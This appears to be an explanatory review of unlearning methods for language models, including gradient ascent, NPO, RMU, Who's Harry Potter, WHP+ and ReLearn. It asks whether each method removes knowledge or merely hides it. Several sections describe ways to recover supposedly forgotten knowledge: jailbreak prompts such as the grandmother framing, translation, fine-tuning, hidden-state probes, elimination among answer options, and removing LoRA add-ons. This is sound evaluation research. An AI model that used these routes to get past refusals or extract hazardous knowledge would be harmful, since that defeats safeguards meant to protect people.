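# Unlearning and obfuscation in large language models: removing knowledge or adding to it

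## What unlearning is meant to achieve, and two questions to ask of any method

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a specified part of what it learned and keeps the rest. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that part may be a private person's biography, the text of a novel, or know-how that would help somebody build a weapon. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and many of them do stop the model from giving the unwanted answers. But this doesn't show whether the information has been removed or is still in the model, hidden by the later training.

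### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments that need little compute, has 124 million weights. Llama 3 8B, a common subject of unlearning research, has about 8 billion. During training, the model is given enormous amounts of text. At each position, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next, and is calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

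Suppose the training text mentions Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century German historian born in the village of Rantzau. Each time his birthplace comes up, gradient descent makes "Rantzau" a little more probable after "Wattenbach was born in". After enough repetitions, the model completes the phrase correctly. Nobody assigned the fact to a particular place in the model. Training has also made millions of other small changes to the same weights, which encode information about German villages, other historians and the grammar of "was born in" all at once.

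Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model has no equivalent of a database row to delete, and that no known technique cleanly locates one piece of information among the parameters and removes it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the information as entangled across millions or billions of parameters. They also report an experiment that should discourage anyone hoping to find the right spot. Researchers restricted unlearning to selected regions of the weights and found that regions chosen at random worked as well as any others.

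### Why people want facts gone

Language models memorise fragments of their training text, including some that contain personal details. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, known as the right to be forgotten. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) cites counterparts in American and Chinese law. Machine-learning researchers commonly read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as stored records. Bogen and her co-authors, a team of computer scientists and legal scholars, caution that this reading is still disputed.

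Copyright raises a similar demand. The *New York Times*, for one, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles as training material.

AI safety researchers are interested in unlearning mainly because it could remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would be safer, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model no longer contains.

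How thoroughly a model must forget depends on the motive for unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees that the information is gone, whereas for harmful knowledge it may be enough that the model doesn't output it. This weaker standard seems right when a company keeps the model on its own servers and monitors its use, but it is much less convincing when anyone can download the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that jailbreaks and fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can make hard-to-reach information easy to reach again.

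### Retraining, and the model it would produce

A developer can remove the influence of any specified set of documents by taking them out of the training data and training a new model from scratch, since documents the model never received cannot have shaped its weights. The technical literature calls this the gold standard, but Bogen and colleagues observe that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's models. Thousands of people might each ask for a deletion, and even a developer who batched the requests would have to pay for retraining repeatedly. Nearly all practical methods therefore start from the finished model and train it a little further.

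Researchers describe unlearning in terms of a forget set, a retain set and a retrained reference. The forget set contains the facts or texts that the model should lose. The retain set contains what it should keep, or in practice a sample of it. The retrained reference is the model that the same training would have produced without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the unlearned model should behave like the retrained one. The retrained reference usually does not exist, but in small experiments researchers can train it and compare the two models.

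This target only requires the model to be as ignorant as it would have been if the data had been left out of training. A model that had read nothing about Wattenbach might still guess from his name that he came from Germany, and unlearning need not prevent that guess. The target also has a limit, because a model retrained without certain documents may still learn the idea they contain. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. Even with every copyrighted picture of him removed from the training data, an image model may still draw something very like him, because it generalises from everything else it has seen.

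### What the training did, and what remains

Of any unlearning method one can ask what the training did to the model, and one can ask what remains in the weights afterwards.

The training may have added content, for example by using rewritten text in which Wattenbach comes from somewhere else. It may have lowered the probability of the old answer without supplying a new one. Some methods scramble the model's hidden states, which are the vectors each layer computes for a piece of text before the model chooses any word. Knowledge editing replaces one association with another and is meant to leave the surrounding facts unchanged.

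A method achieves removal if the information is no longer in the weights, and suppression if the weights still hold the information but the model no longer shows it. Researchers use these terms loosely. Bogen and colleagues apply them to two goals (removing the influence of training data and keeping content out of the outputs), while Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intended. Their survey also collects evidence that methods designed for removal often only suppress.

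In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) connect the two questions. They argue that training on incorrect or irrelevant content is knowledge addition, and that the result is obfuscation when it merely hides the old fact. They picture the model's knowledge as a graph, with a line running from Wattenbach to Rantzau. Obfuscation draws new lines, to Berlin or New York, and leaves the old one in place, while real unlearning would cut the old line. The graph is a helpful simplification, but weights contain no separate lines, and training on new content changes the same numbers that encoded the old. Whether the old fact survives therefore has to be tested case by case, even for methods that add nothing.

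A small experiment in Kaleem (2026), *Compared to What?*, shows why. Kaleem invented 156 people, gave each a birthplace from a list of twelve cities, and taught most of these facts to two small language models. He then built versions whose internal condition he knew in advance. One had learned all the taught facts. Another was retrained without the 48 people in the forget set. For others, he trained the fully taught model to stop giving the 48 answers but froze its lower layers, so those layers still computed whatever they had computed before about a person's birthplace.

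Ordinary questions did not distinguish these last models from models that had never learned the facts. Kaleem's measure runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that a test cannot distinguish two models. The questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58, even when he rephrased them. Tests that examined the models' internals, or measured how fast they relearned the facts, scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

When he applied the same kind of training to the whole network, the result was different. A simple classifier reading the hidden states found no more trace of the birthplaces than in a model that had never learned them, yet the model still relearned them much faster than such a model would. So what remained after training depended on which layers the training could change, and two reasonable tests disagreed about what remained. This is a single-author preprint about two small models and facts taught shortly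 before the unlearning, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. Whatever the exact figures, a description of the training is not enough to determine what knowledge is left.

The design of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to save memory during training, shows the same thing without any measurement. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. Removing the add-on restores the original model, including its stored facts, whatever the add-on learned to do.

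### Four methods and their losses

Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and let $p_0(y|x)$ be the same probability under the original model.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Its loss is

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

and making it smaller makes the old answers less probable. The hope is that ascent will undo what descent did. Nothing guarantees this, since the steps that taught the fact came interleaved with steps that taught everything else. The loss also has no floor. A logarithm can fall forever, and Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the push on the weights stays about equally strong after the answer has already become improbable. In their experiments on language models, general ability soon dropped to zero and the output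 turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Using the ordinary prediction loss on each set, Deeb and Roger write it as

$$L_{GD} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training protects the retain set. At $\alpha = 0$ it becomes gradient ascent. The protection reaches only as far as the retain set does. Gradient ascent attacks every token of a forgotten text, harmless ones included, so a phrase such as "who is the author of" suffers too unless the retain set contains it and repairs the damage.

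Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the descent down. Zhang and colleagues took a standard technique for training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and dropped the preferred half. The loss that remains is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The loss in negative preference optimization (NPO) cannot fall below zero. Each training step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model. Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a far simpler model, the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Developers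 usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

The slowdown can come late. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Kaleem used for NPO, the multiplier falls to one half only when the answer's probability has dropped to about 1/59,000 of its original value. That may be part of why his NPO models pushed the correct city's probability too low. On GPT-2, its average log-probability ended at −33 or −36, against −9 in a model that had never learned it. Some of that gap was general damage, since the correct answers for people whom no model had learned about also became less likely.

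Sun and colleagues class NPO as an early form of obfuscation, arguing that it makes false statements more probable than true ones. But NPO's loss contains no false statements. It lowers the probability of old content without training on new content, and other answers gain only because probabilities must add up to one. Zhang and colleagues list losses with replacement answers separately. Users may see similar output from either kind of loss, since Zhang and colleagues' NPO model, trained with a retain term, gave fluent, wrong answers to questions from the forget set. The method's name does not tell us what stays in the weights.

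Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states instead of answers. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ the state that the original model computes there. As Ren and colleagues give it, the loss is

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - cu\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2.$$

The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction of length one, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that the entries of $u$ come from random numbers between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the hidden states of hazardous text towards this meaningless target, while the second keeps those of harmless text where they were.

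Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that should forget that a person's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If the hidden states for both parents become the same random vector, the later layers cannot distinguish them, so the model must give the same answer when asked about either parent's job.

RMU grew out of the WMDP project. In one version, Li and colleagues steered along the difference between the hidden states for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" at some hazardous subject. They found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough, which saves memory and leaves the weights of every other layer unchanged.

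### The usual test sets

Most experiments use a few standard datasets. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning) uses real people with Wikipedia pages, and MUSE uses books and news articles. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish.

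For TOFU and MUSE, the experimenter first fine-tunes the model on the material and then tries to remove it, which makes it practical to retrain a reference model without that material. WMDP targets knowledge the model picked up in its original training. This difference affects how well results generalize, because a fact learned during brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one that appeared throughout the original training data.

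The scores mostly measure a model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues had a model forget a tenth of TOFU's authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method to reach meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish certain output scores from those of the retrained model. This is a demanding standard for behaviour, but Kaleem's locked-layer models show that two models' behaviour can match while their contents differ.

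### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory help describe more exactly what knowledge remains in a model after unlearning. For example, a model might be asked where Wattenbach was born and given five options: Rantzau, Berlin, Vienna, Geneva and Hamburg.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. One multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

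$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Before unlearning, the model might put 0.9 on Rantzau and 0.025 on each of the other four. The large probability contributes about 0.095 to the entropy and each small one about 0.092, for a total of about 0.46. If the model put 0.2 on each option, the entropy would be ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five options.

Sun and colleagues expect obfuscation to leave a model less uncertain than real ignorance would, because false content moves probability to a few distractors instead of spreading it out. Suppose that training on a false biography leaves 0.45 on Rantzau, puts another 0.45 on Berlin and divides the rest equally among the other places. The entropy is then about 1.06, and a question that rules out Berlin will bring Rantzau back to the top. They use the uncertainty of a model that never had the fact as the standard for comparison. This could be below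 the maximum of 1.61, since such a model might favour the German places because of the surname.

However, entropy doesn't depend on which option gets the probability. A model that puts 0.9 on Berlin scores the same 0.46 as one that puts 0.9 on Rantzau. If training pushes Rantzau down to 0.0001 and divides the rest equally among the other four options, the entropy is 1.39, not far from the maximum, yet anyone who sees the five numbers can identify the true birthplace by its suspiciously low probability. This is a realistic worry, because Kaleem found the correct answers far below the level expected from ignorance.

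Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Deeb and Roger apply it to the weights. As an example, suppose there are five equally likely versions of history, each with Wattenbach born in a different one of the five places, and a model is trained on the books of each. An investigator receives one set of weights and has to work out which history it came from. Without the weights, the investigator's uncertainty is ln 5, about 1.61. If the weights identify the history with certainty, the mutual information is the whole 1.61. If they justify only 0.9 confidence in one place and 0.025 in each of the others, an uncertainty of 0.46 remains, and the mutual information is the difference, about 1.15.

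On this account, removal brings the mutual information to zero, so after unlearning the weights do not depend in any predictable way on where Wattenbach was born. Deeb and Roger restrict the test to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

A model's answers can thus have the full 1.61 of entropy while its weights carry the full 1.61 of mutual information about the birthplace. This happens if a late layer makes all five answers equally likely while earlier layers still compute the right one. Nobody can repeat the history of a model with billions of weights five times, or try every way of reading those weights, so experimenters test for the information indirectly. They change the format of the question, retrain the model briefly on neighbouring facts or inspect its hidden states, and see whether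 Rantzau turns up.

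## Who's Harry Potter: forgetting by training on replacement text

The clearest early case of knowledge addition came from Microsoft. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot model Meta had recently released, forget J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. Training the model had taken Meta more than 184,000 GPU-hours. The paper reports that the forgetting took about one GPU-hour, but elsewhere gives half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Both figures seem to leave out the preparatory steps.

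Eldan and Russinovich gave up on gradient ascent after poor results. They expected it to damage the model's handling of harmless phrases such as "my name is". They also saw a problem with sentences that have two likely answers. For "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gave nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Ron" slowly at first, because the push is weak while an answer is very probable. Once "Ron" has fallen far enough, "Hermione" becomes the most likely answer.

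"Who's Harry Potter" finds a substitute for each token in the books. This substitute, called the generic prediction, is an estimate of what the retrained reference, a model trained without the books, would predict at that point in the text.

### Building the replacement text

Eldan and Russinovich had no way to train the books out of the model, but they could easily train it further on them. They trained a copy for three epochs on 3.1 million tokens, which comprised the novels and about a million tokens of synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopaedia-style entries. This "reinforced" model completed "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when the prompt contained no reference to Harry Potter.

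Comparing the two models shows which words belong to the books. A language model first gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a token's score rose during the extra training, the token probably has something to do with Harry Potter. The formula for the generic prediction subtracts that rise, several times over, from the original score:

$$g_t = b_t - \alpha \max(0,\; r_t - b_t).$$

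For each possible next token $t$, $b_t$ is the original model's score, $r_t$ is the reinforced model's score and $g_t$ is the generic score. The maximum replaces negative differences with zero, so only increases from $b_t$ to $r_t$ affect the generic score. The multiplier $\alpha$ was 5.

This comparison fails in some common situations. The original model may score "Ron" highest, while the reinforced model, having learned more of the plot, scores "Hermione" highest. The formula then lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the top prediction. The comparison also fails when a famous name in the text already makes the original model's prediction nearly certain, because extra training barely changes the scores and leaves little to subtract.

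The second component was a dictionary that paired expressions peculiar to the books with generic equivalents. To build it, Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and had it list the expressions and a replacement for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry", "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They collected about 1,500 pairs, made the swaps throughout the text and recorded what the original model predicted for the altered passages.

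"Who's Harry Potter" also considers a shortcut, altering the model so that it handles the word "Harry" exactly as it handles "Jon". It rejects this because a user could switch the names in the prompt, translate the answer back, and recover all the old knowledge. In the terms used here, the shortcut would be suppression. The aim was to break the link between Harry Potter and magic.

The full procedure combines the two techniques by using the scores from the renamed passage in place of $b_t$. The token with the highest generic score becomes the replacement. *Who's Harry Potter* then fine-tuned the original model for roughly 150 steps to predict the replacement tokens from the unaltered novels.

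Swapping names after "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" would make the next word "Jon", which teaches the model to contradict itself. The method therefore counted a swapped term towards the loss only at its first appearance in each block of 512 tokens, and lowered the scores of stand-ins for terms that had already appeared.

In the published sample of training data, the replacement text would suit any novel. In a scene with Hermione and Ron, "her" replaces "Ron", "Jack" replaces "Harry", and the model must predict "gaze" instead of "wands" after "They directed their". The sample doesn't give Harry Potter a different life story, so it looks milder than the description by Sun and colleagues, who say the method overwhelms a model with information about other individuals.

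### "Harry Potter studies"

The sentence "Harry Potter studies" shows how the pieces fit together. The name swap turns it into something like "Jon studies". Suppose the models give three possible next words the following scores, which are invented for the example:

| Next word | Original model after "Jon studies" | Reinforced model after "Harry Potter studies" | Five times the rise | Generic score |
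|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 2.0 | 7.0 | 25.0 | −23.0 |
| at | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| the | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.8 |

"Magic" is ruled out. "At" has the highest score on the renamed sentence alone, but it loses a point because the reinforced model predicts "at Hogwarts". The replacement token is therefore "the", and fine-tuning raises its probability after the original words, "Harry Potter studies".

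The real model changed in much the same way. Before fine-tuning, it gave "magic" a probability of 0.22 and "the" 0.09. After 120 steps, "magic" had fallen to 0.0000 and "the" had risen to 0.57. "Law" started at zero and briefly reached 0.04.

### The results in 2023

Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's "familiarity" with the books by giving it 300 unfinished passages and having GPT-4 judge whether each completion revealed knowledge of the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, with most of the drop in the first 20 training steps. A second score, which added up the probability of words that would reveal such knowledge on 30 prompts, fell from 0.244 to 0.006. General ability declined little across seven standard benchmarks. The largest loss was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the score fell from 0.440 to 0.414.

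After this training, the model answered that Harry Potter was a British actor, writer and director when asked who he was. In its output, his two best friends were now a talking cat and a dragon.

Both ingredients contributed. Without the name swaps, the method failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The name swaps alone could reduce the model's familiarity with Harry Potter to the same level, but they harmed its general ability more.

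The model still revealed some knowledge of the books. Given a sentence about the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it correctly filled in "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich warned that their prompts might miss knowledge a determined attacker could find, and that the books' many unusual names had probably made unlearning easier than it would be with a textbook. They published the model and invited others to try to extract what was left.

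### Eight tests of the released model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In their run of the familiarity test, the released model scored 0.09, 77 per cent below the original Llama-2. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a much lower score of 0.007. Both scores depend on an automated judge, so the relative drop is safer to use than either score.

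Four of the tests tried to push familiarity back up:

- They translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models did much worse, and the unlearned one stayed behind the original, so the forgetting seemed to carry over. Llama-2's weakness in these languages limits what the test can show.
- They tried two jailbreak prompts. In one, the user's grandmother used to read the books aloud and the user is starting to forget the details. Familiarity rose modestly.
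- They put the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, into the prompt. Familiarity rose again, and the gap to the original model narrowed.
- They fine-tuned both models on 800 and then 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 1 and 10 per cent of the whole series. With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the level of the original Llama-2 before any such training, though it remained behind a Llama-2 that had received the same sentences.

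The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because a model learns a lot from 8,000 sentences. Lynch and colleagues had no comparison model without prior knowledge of Harry Potter, so they could not tell how much knowledge fine-tuning restored and how much it added.

Their fifth test is more damaging. A model scores higher on Familiarity when it produces Harry Potter vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had trained the unlearned model to avoid. So they had GPT-4 write a trivia set of 1,239 questions. On two-option questions, where the model only has to answer A or B, the gap between the unlearned model and the original shrank greatly. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. A model ignorant of the books might guess many of the two-option answers, especially when the wrong one is implausible, but the short-answer result is harder to explain away because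 those questions offer no options.

For the sixth test, they trained simple classifiers to identify the correct option from the models' hidden states. On easy questions, the classifiers did as well with the unlearned model as with the original. On hard questions, where the wrong option also came from Harry Potter's world, the classifiers trained with correct answers showed a small gap between the two models.

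Instructing the original Llama-2, with no further training, to pretend it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered its familiarity with the series, but not to the level of the unlearned model. In a test for side effects, the unlearned model was also less familiar with four of five neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

Others recovered the old facts with less effort. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows a model that was supposed to have forgotten the series answering in Russian that Harry Potter is a character in J. K. Rowling's novels. This seems to conflict with the translation test, although a few correct answers are compatible with a lower average. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a converted copy of the released model correctly explained that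 a muggle is a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but wrongly named Terry Pratchett as their author.

The evidence fits suppression much better than removal. The training changed how the model continued a Harry Potter story, but the model could still answer many of the questions about the books that it could answer before.

### Borrowed names, and an argument for why they should work

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, adapted the method to real people and created the WPU dataset to test it. Their teacher is the original model, and it receives the target's own Wikipedia page under a different name. For Wattenbach, training goes as follows:

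1. Replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" with, say, "Paul Marston" throughout the page, and add an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Move any probability on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's.
4. Repeat this with other names and average the results.
5. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, to give those averaged probabilities when it reads the page with Wattenbach's real name.

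The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu and colleagues' full method averages over twenty borrowed names. They call the version with only one borrowed name WHP+.

The third step prevents a failure seen in a trial that skipped it. With Donald Trump as the borrowed name, the student gave Trump's name when asked for the birth name of the actress Dany Robin.

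Sun and colleagues describe a different version of WHP+, in which the teacher generates passages about unrelated people and the target's name replaces theirs before the student learns the teacher's word probabilities. This is a clearer case of adding knowledge, since the student trains on an entirely false biography. Liu and colleagues also tried fictitious biographies written by GPT-4, which hid the correct answers about as well as the real pages did. A company could therefore train a model to stop revealing facts about someone without training on those facts again.

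Liu and colleagues justify the name changes with a causal argument. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next token and $E$ the facts of Wattenbach's life. Those facts influence both the text that people write about him and the words that follow it. In statistics, a variable that affects two others in this way is a confounder, and it makes them go together more than the direct link between them would. A model that has learned about Wattenbach exploits the extra connection. To imitate ignorance, one should fix the text at some $x$ and average over all the lives he might have led:

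$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e).$$

Here $do(X=x)$ means setting the text by intervention instead of letting the facts of Wattenbach's life shape it. Each $e$ is a possible history. In the real one, he was born in 1819 in Rantzau, and in another he might have been born in 1923 in New York.

The trained model can supply predictions only for the real history, so its prediction for a borrowed name, Paul Marston, stands in for a world in which Wattenbach had Marston's life. Averaging over many people spreads the probability across many birthplaces. The model should keep what it has learned about Rantzau as a place, since nobody changed that name.

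The argument assumes that the facts about everyone and everything else stay fixed, and that the text leads from the person to the facts. A sentence such as "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach" breaks the second assumption because it leads from the fact to the person. The practice also departs a little from the theory, which calls for the lives of real people. Liu and colleagues found that little-known names worked better, so they had GPT-4 make up all twenty. The teacher's average then consists mostly of guesses about unfamiliar names, which may be closer to ignorance anyway. But the names range from Heinrich Pfeiffer to Najaf Mansoor, so the average may lose the hint of German origin that a retrained model would still get from Wattenbach's surname.

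A larger gap is that the equation describes only output probabilities, not what happens to the old fact in the student's weights. It gives a reason to think the teacher's answers resemble those of an ignorant model, and the student learns to give similar answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

Their tests on Llama-2-7B-chat showed better behaviour. In one comparison, the student trained on twenty names gave a no-information reply to 84 per cent of questions about its targets, against 49 per cent for their re-implementation of the original method. That re-implementation used only the name swaps, without the reinforced model, so the comparison may understate how well Eldan and Russinovich's procedure works.

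Using more names made the student's probabilities flatter and made it reply more often that it didn't know. On TOFU, however, the version with one name came closer to the retrained reference, whose probabilities were more uneven. A model that has never learned a fact may well make a confident wrong guess, so "I don't know", though the most agreeable answer, isn't always the closest match to how such a model behaves.

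### The practical case for replacement text

The main advantage of training on replacement text is stability. The model has a definite target, and the loss can fall no further once the model reproduces it, whereas gradient ascent can keep increasing the loss without limit.

In one example, Liu and colleagues asked each unlearned model what professions Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, had practised. The gradient-ascent model produced a string of Vs, and the NPO model began writing about Pope Benedict XVI. WHP+ invented a Swiss-Italian physician, while the version with twenty names replied that it could find no information about Varchi.

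Their method also did little damage to other knowledge, even though it used no retain set, but they did measure some loss of general ability. The forgetting held up against the two jailbreaks they tried. On their 100-point scale of forgetting, the twenty-name model scored 86 on ordinary questions and 76 under the stronger attack, which appends specially optimised vectors to the question, while NPO fell from 80 to 60. Instructing the original model to withhold the information scored 83, but this dropped to 5 when another attack filled the prompt with examples of answered questions.

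Sun and colleagues object to calling any of these methods unlearning, but accept that they are more stable than their predecessors and distort other knowledge very little. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that multiple-choice tests understate the harm done by methods such as NPO, because these tests don't detect damage to free-form answers.

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explicitly proposed unlearning by learning as a general principle. They argue that lowering the probability of a correct answer raises that of the next most likely answer, which may also be sensitive. If training keeps lowering whichever answer is most likely, the probability ends up on random words. They prefer to teach the model an acceptable answer instead.

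The method starts with a question from the forget set, such as how fans can contact a particular person. A second language model rewrites the question in four ways, by rephrasing it, adding context, adding noise or changing its logic. It then writes a relevant but deliberately vague answer to each version, for instance that fans can use "conventional electronic communication channels". A further step checks the new answers for private details. The original model then trains on these answers with the ordinary prediction loss, alongside general questions and the retain set. An additional loss term keeps its predictions on the retain set close to what they were.

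Xu and colleagues tested ReLearn on TOFU and on KnowUnDo, a dataset of questions about sensitive content. They defined the forgetting rate as the share of answers that leave out the key details or contradict the correct answer. On TOFU, Llama-2-7B-chat had a forgetting rate of 81 per cent after ReLearn and retained 98 per cent of the knowledge it was meant to keep. With NPO and a retain term, the forgetting rate was 100 per cent, but the model retained only 54 per cent. On KnowUnDo, replies to questions from the forget set averaged 4.94 out of 5 for fluency with ReLearn and 1.12 with NPO. Three volunteers who did not know which model had written each reply found the same difference in quality.

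The comparison may make ReLearn look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues had obtained fluent answers from NPO with a retain term, and Xu and colleagues' results include an NPO variant with a fluency of 4.65, although it kept only 35 per cent of the knowledge it was meant to retain. ReLearn also lost some of this knowledge on KnowUnDo, where it kept 74 per cent, down from 98 per cent before unlearning. Preparing the data and training for that dataset took four hours and required the second model to process about 1.5 million tokens.

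ReLearn looks like a good way to stop a chatbot from giving out somebody's address while keeping it useful. It is much weaker as evidence of removal, because its forgetting rate counts a false answer as a success even if the true one is still in the weights.

Xu and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into the words they would produce. For "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is", the original model's layers gave part of the real address. After ReLearn, they gave related words such as "located" and "address", but not the answer. This suggests that ReLearn affects earlier layers as well as the final choice of words, though another way of reading the hidden states might still find the address. They trained the model with LoRA, so anyone who can remove the added weights gets the address back.

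## Probing questions about ten people, and a method that evens out the answers

When a model gives a false birthplace for Wilhelm Wattenbach, it may have lost the true one, or the false one may simply have become more probable. Sun and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with probing questions, which ask for the same fact in a different format, such as yes-or-no or multiple choice. They presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, along with a new training method that they claim removes knowledge instead of hiding it.

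### Recovery by elimination

Sun and colleagues picture a model's knowledge as a graph. In this graph, the edge (line) from Wattenbach to Rantzau survives training on false biographies. Rantzau becomes less probable only because new edges to other places take a share of the probability. A question that rules out those places should therefore make the model answer Rantzau again.

Suppose that after such training the model gives Rantzau a probability of 0.3, Berlin 0.5, and Vienna, Geneva and Hamburg a total of 0.2. It will usually answer Berlin when asked directly. Somebody who knows from another source that Wattenbach wasn't born in Berlin can rule that option out. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 raises Rantzau to 0.6. If the model had instead given every place 0.2, the same step would raise Rantzau only to 0.25, the same as each of the other three.

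The arithmetic assumes that when Berlin is ruled out, the model redistributes its probability among the other places in proportion to their own probabilities. Real models may not do this, because rewording the question changes the hidden states from the start. Elimination also works only if the true answer is still more probable than the other remaining places. If training had lowered Rantzau's probability to 0.0001, it would still be in last place after Berlin was ruled out. The argument therefore fits training that plants a few strong distractors, but has little bearing on methods that directly lower the true answer's probability.

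### What false biographies did to five pairs of people

To test the prediction, Sun and colleagues used the WPU subset of ten people in five pairs. For each pair, they trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to forget both people, then averaged the results over the pairs. Their version of WHP+ trained the model on false biographies under the targets' names.

WHP+ did well on open-ended questions, which were scored by ROUGE-L recall, a measure of how much of the true answer's wording a reply contains. The score fell from 53.04 to 21.01 out of 100 on questions about the targets, but only from 91.17 to 90.12 on questions about other people. When asked what position Wattenbach held at Berlin, the model replied that he had been Chancellor of Germany.

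The false content also affected knowledge the model was supposed to keep. For example, the model now placed the village of Rantzau in New York State. Sun and colleagues blame a training passage that substituted the United States for Germany.

They then asked 238 multiple-choice questions about the targets. Each question had five options: the true answer, one false answer from the training biographies and three false answers from elsewhere. The original model got 74.26 per cent right and the WHP+ model 36.73 per cent, while random guessing would give 20 per cent. The average probability of the option from the false biographies rose from 0.03 to 0.29, so the training did shift the model towards the planted answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that WHP+ leaves the knowledge in place, and that a person who supplies a list of candidate answers can often retrieve it.

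The breakdown by pair is less tidy than the average:

| Pair | Original model | After WHP+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.75% | 40.58% |
| 2 | 72.50% | 32.50% |
| 3 | 57.35% | 20.59% |
| 4 | 100.00% | 18.18% |
| 5 | 48.72% | 71.79% |

The fifth pair accounts for about three-fifths of the margin over chance. Without it, the WHP+ average is 28 per cent. On pairs 3 and 4 the model did no better than random guessing, although the original model had answered every question about pair 4 correctly.

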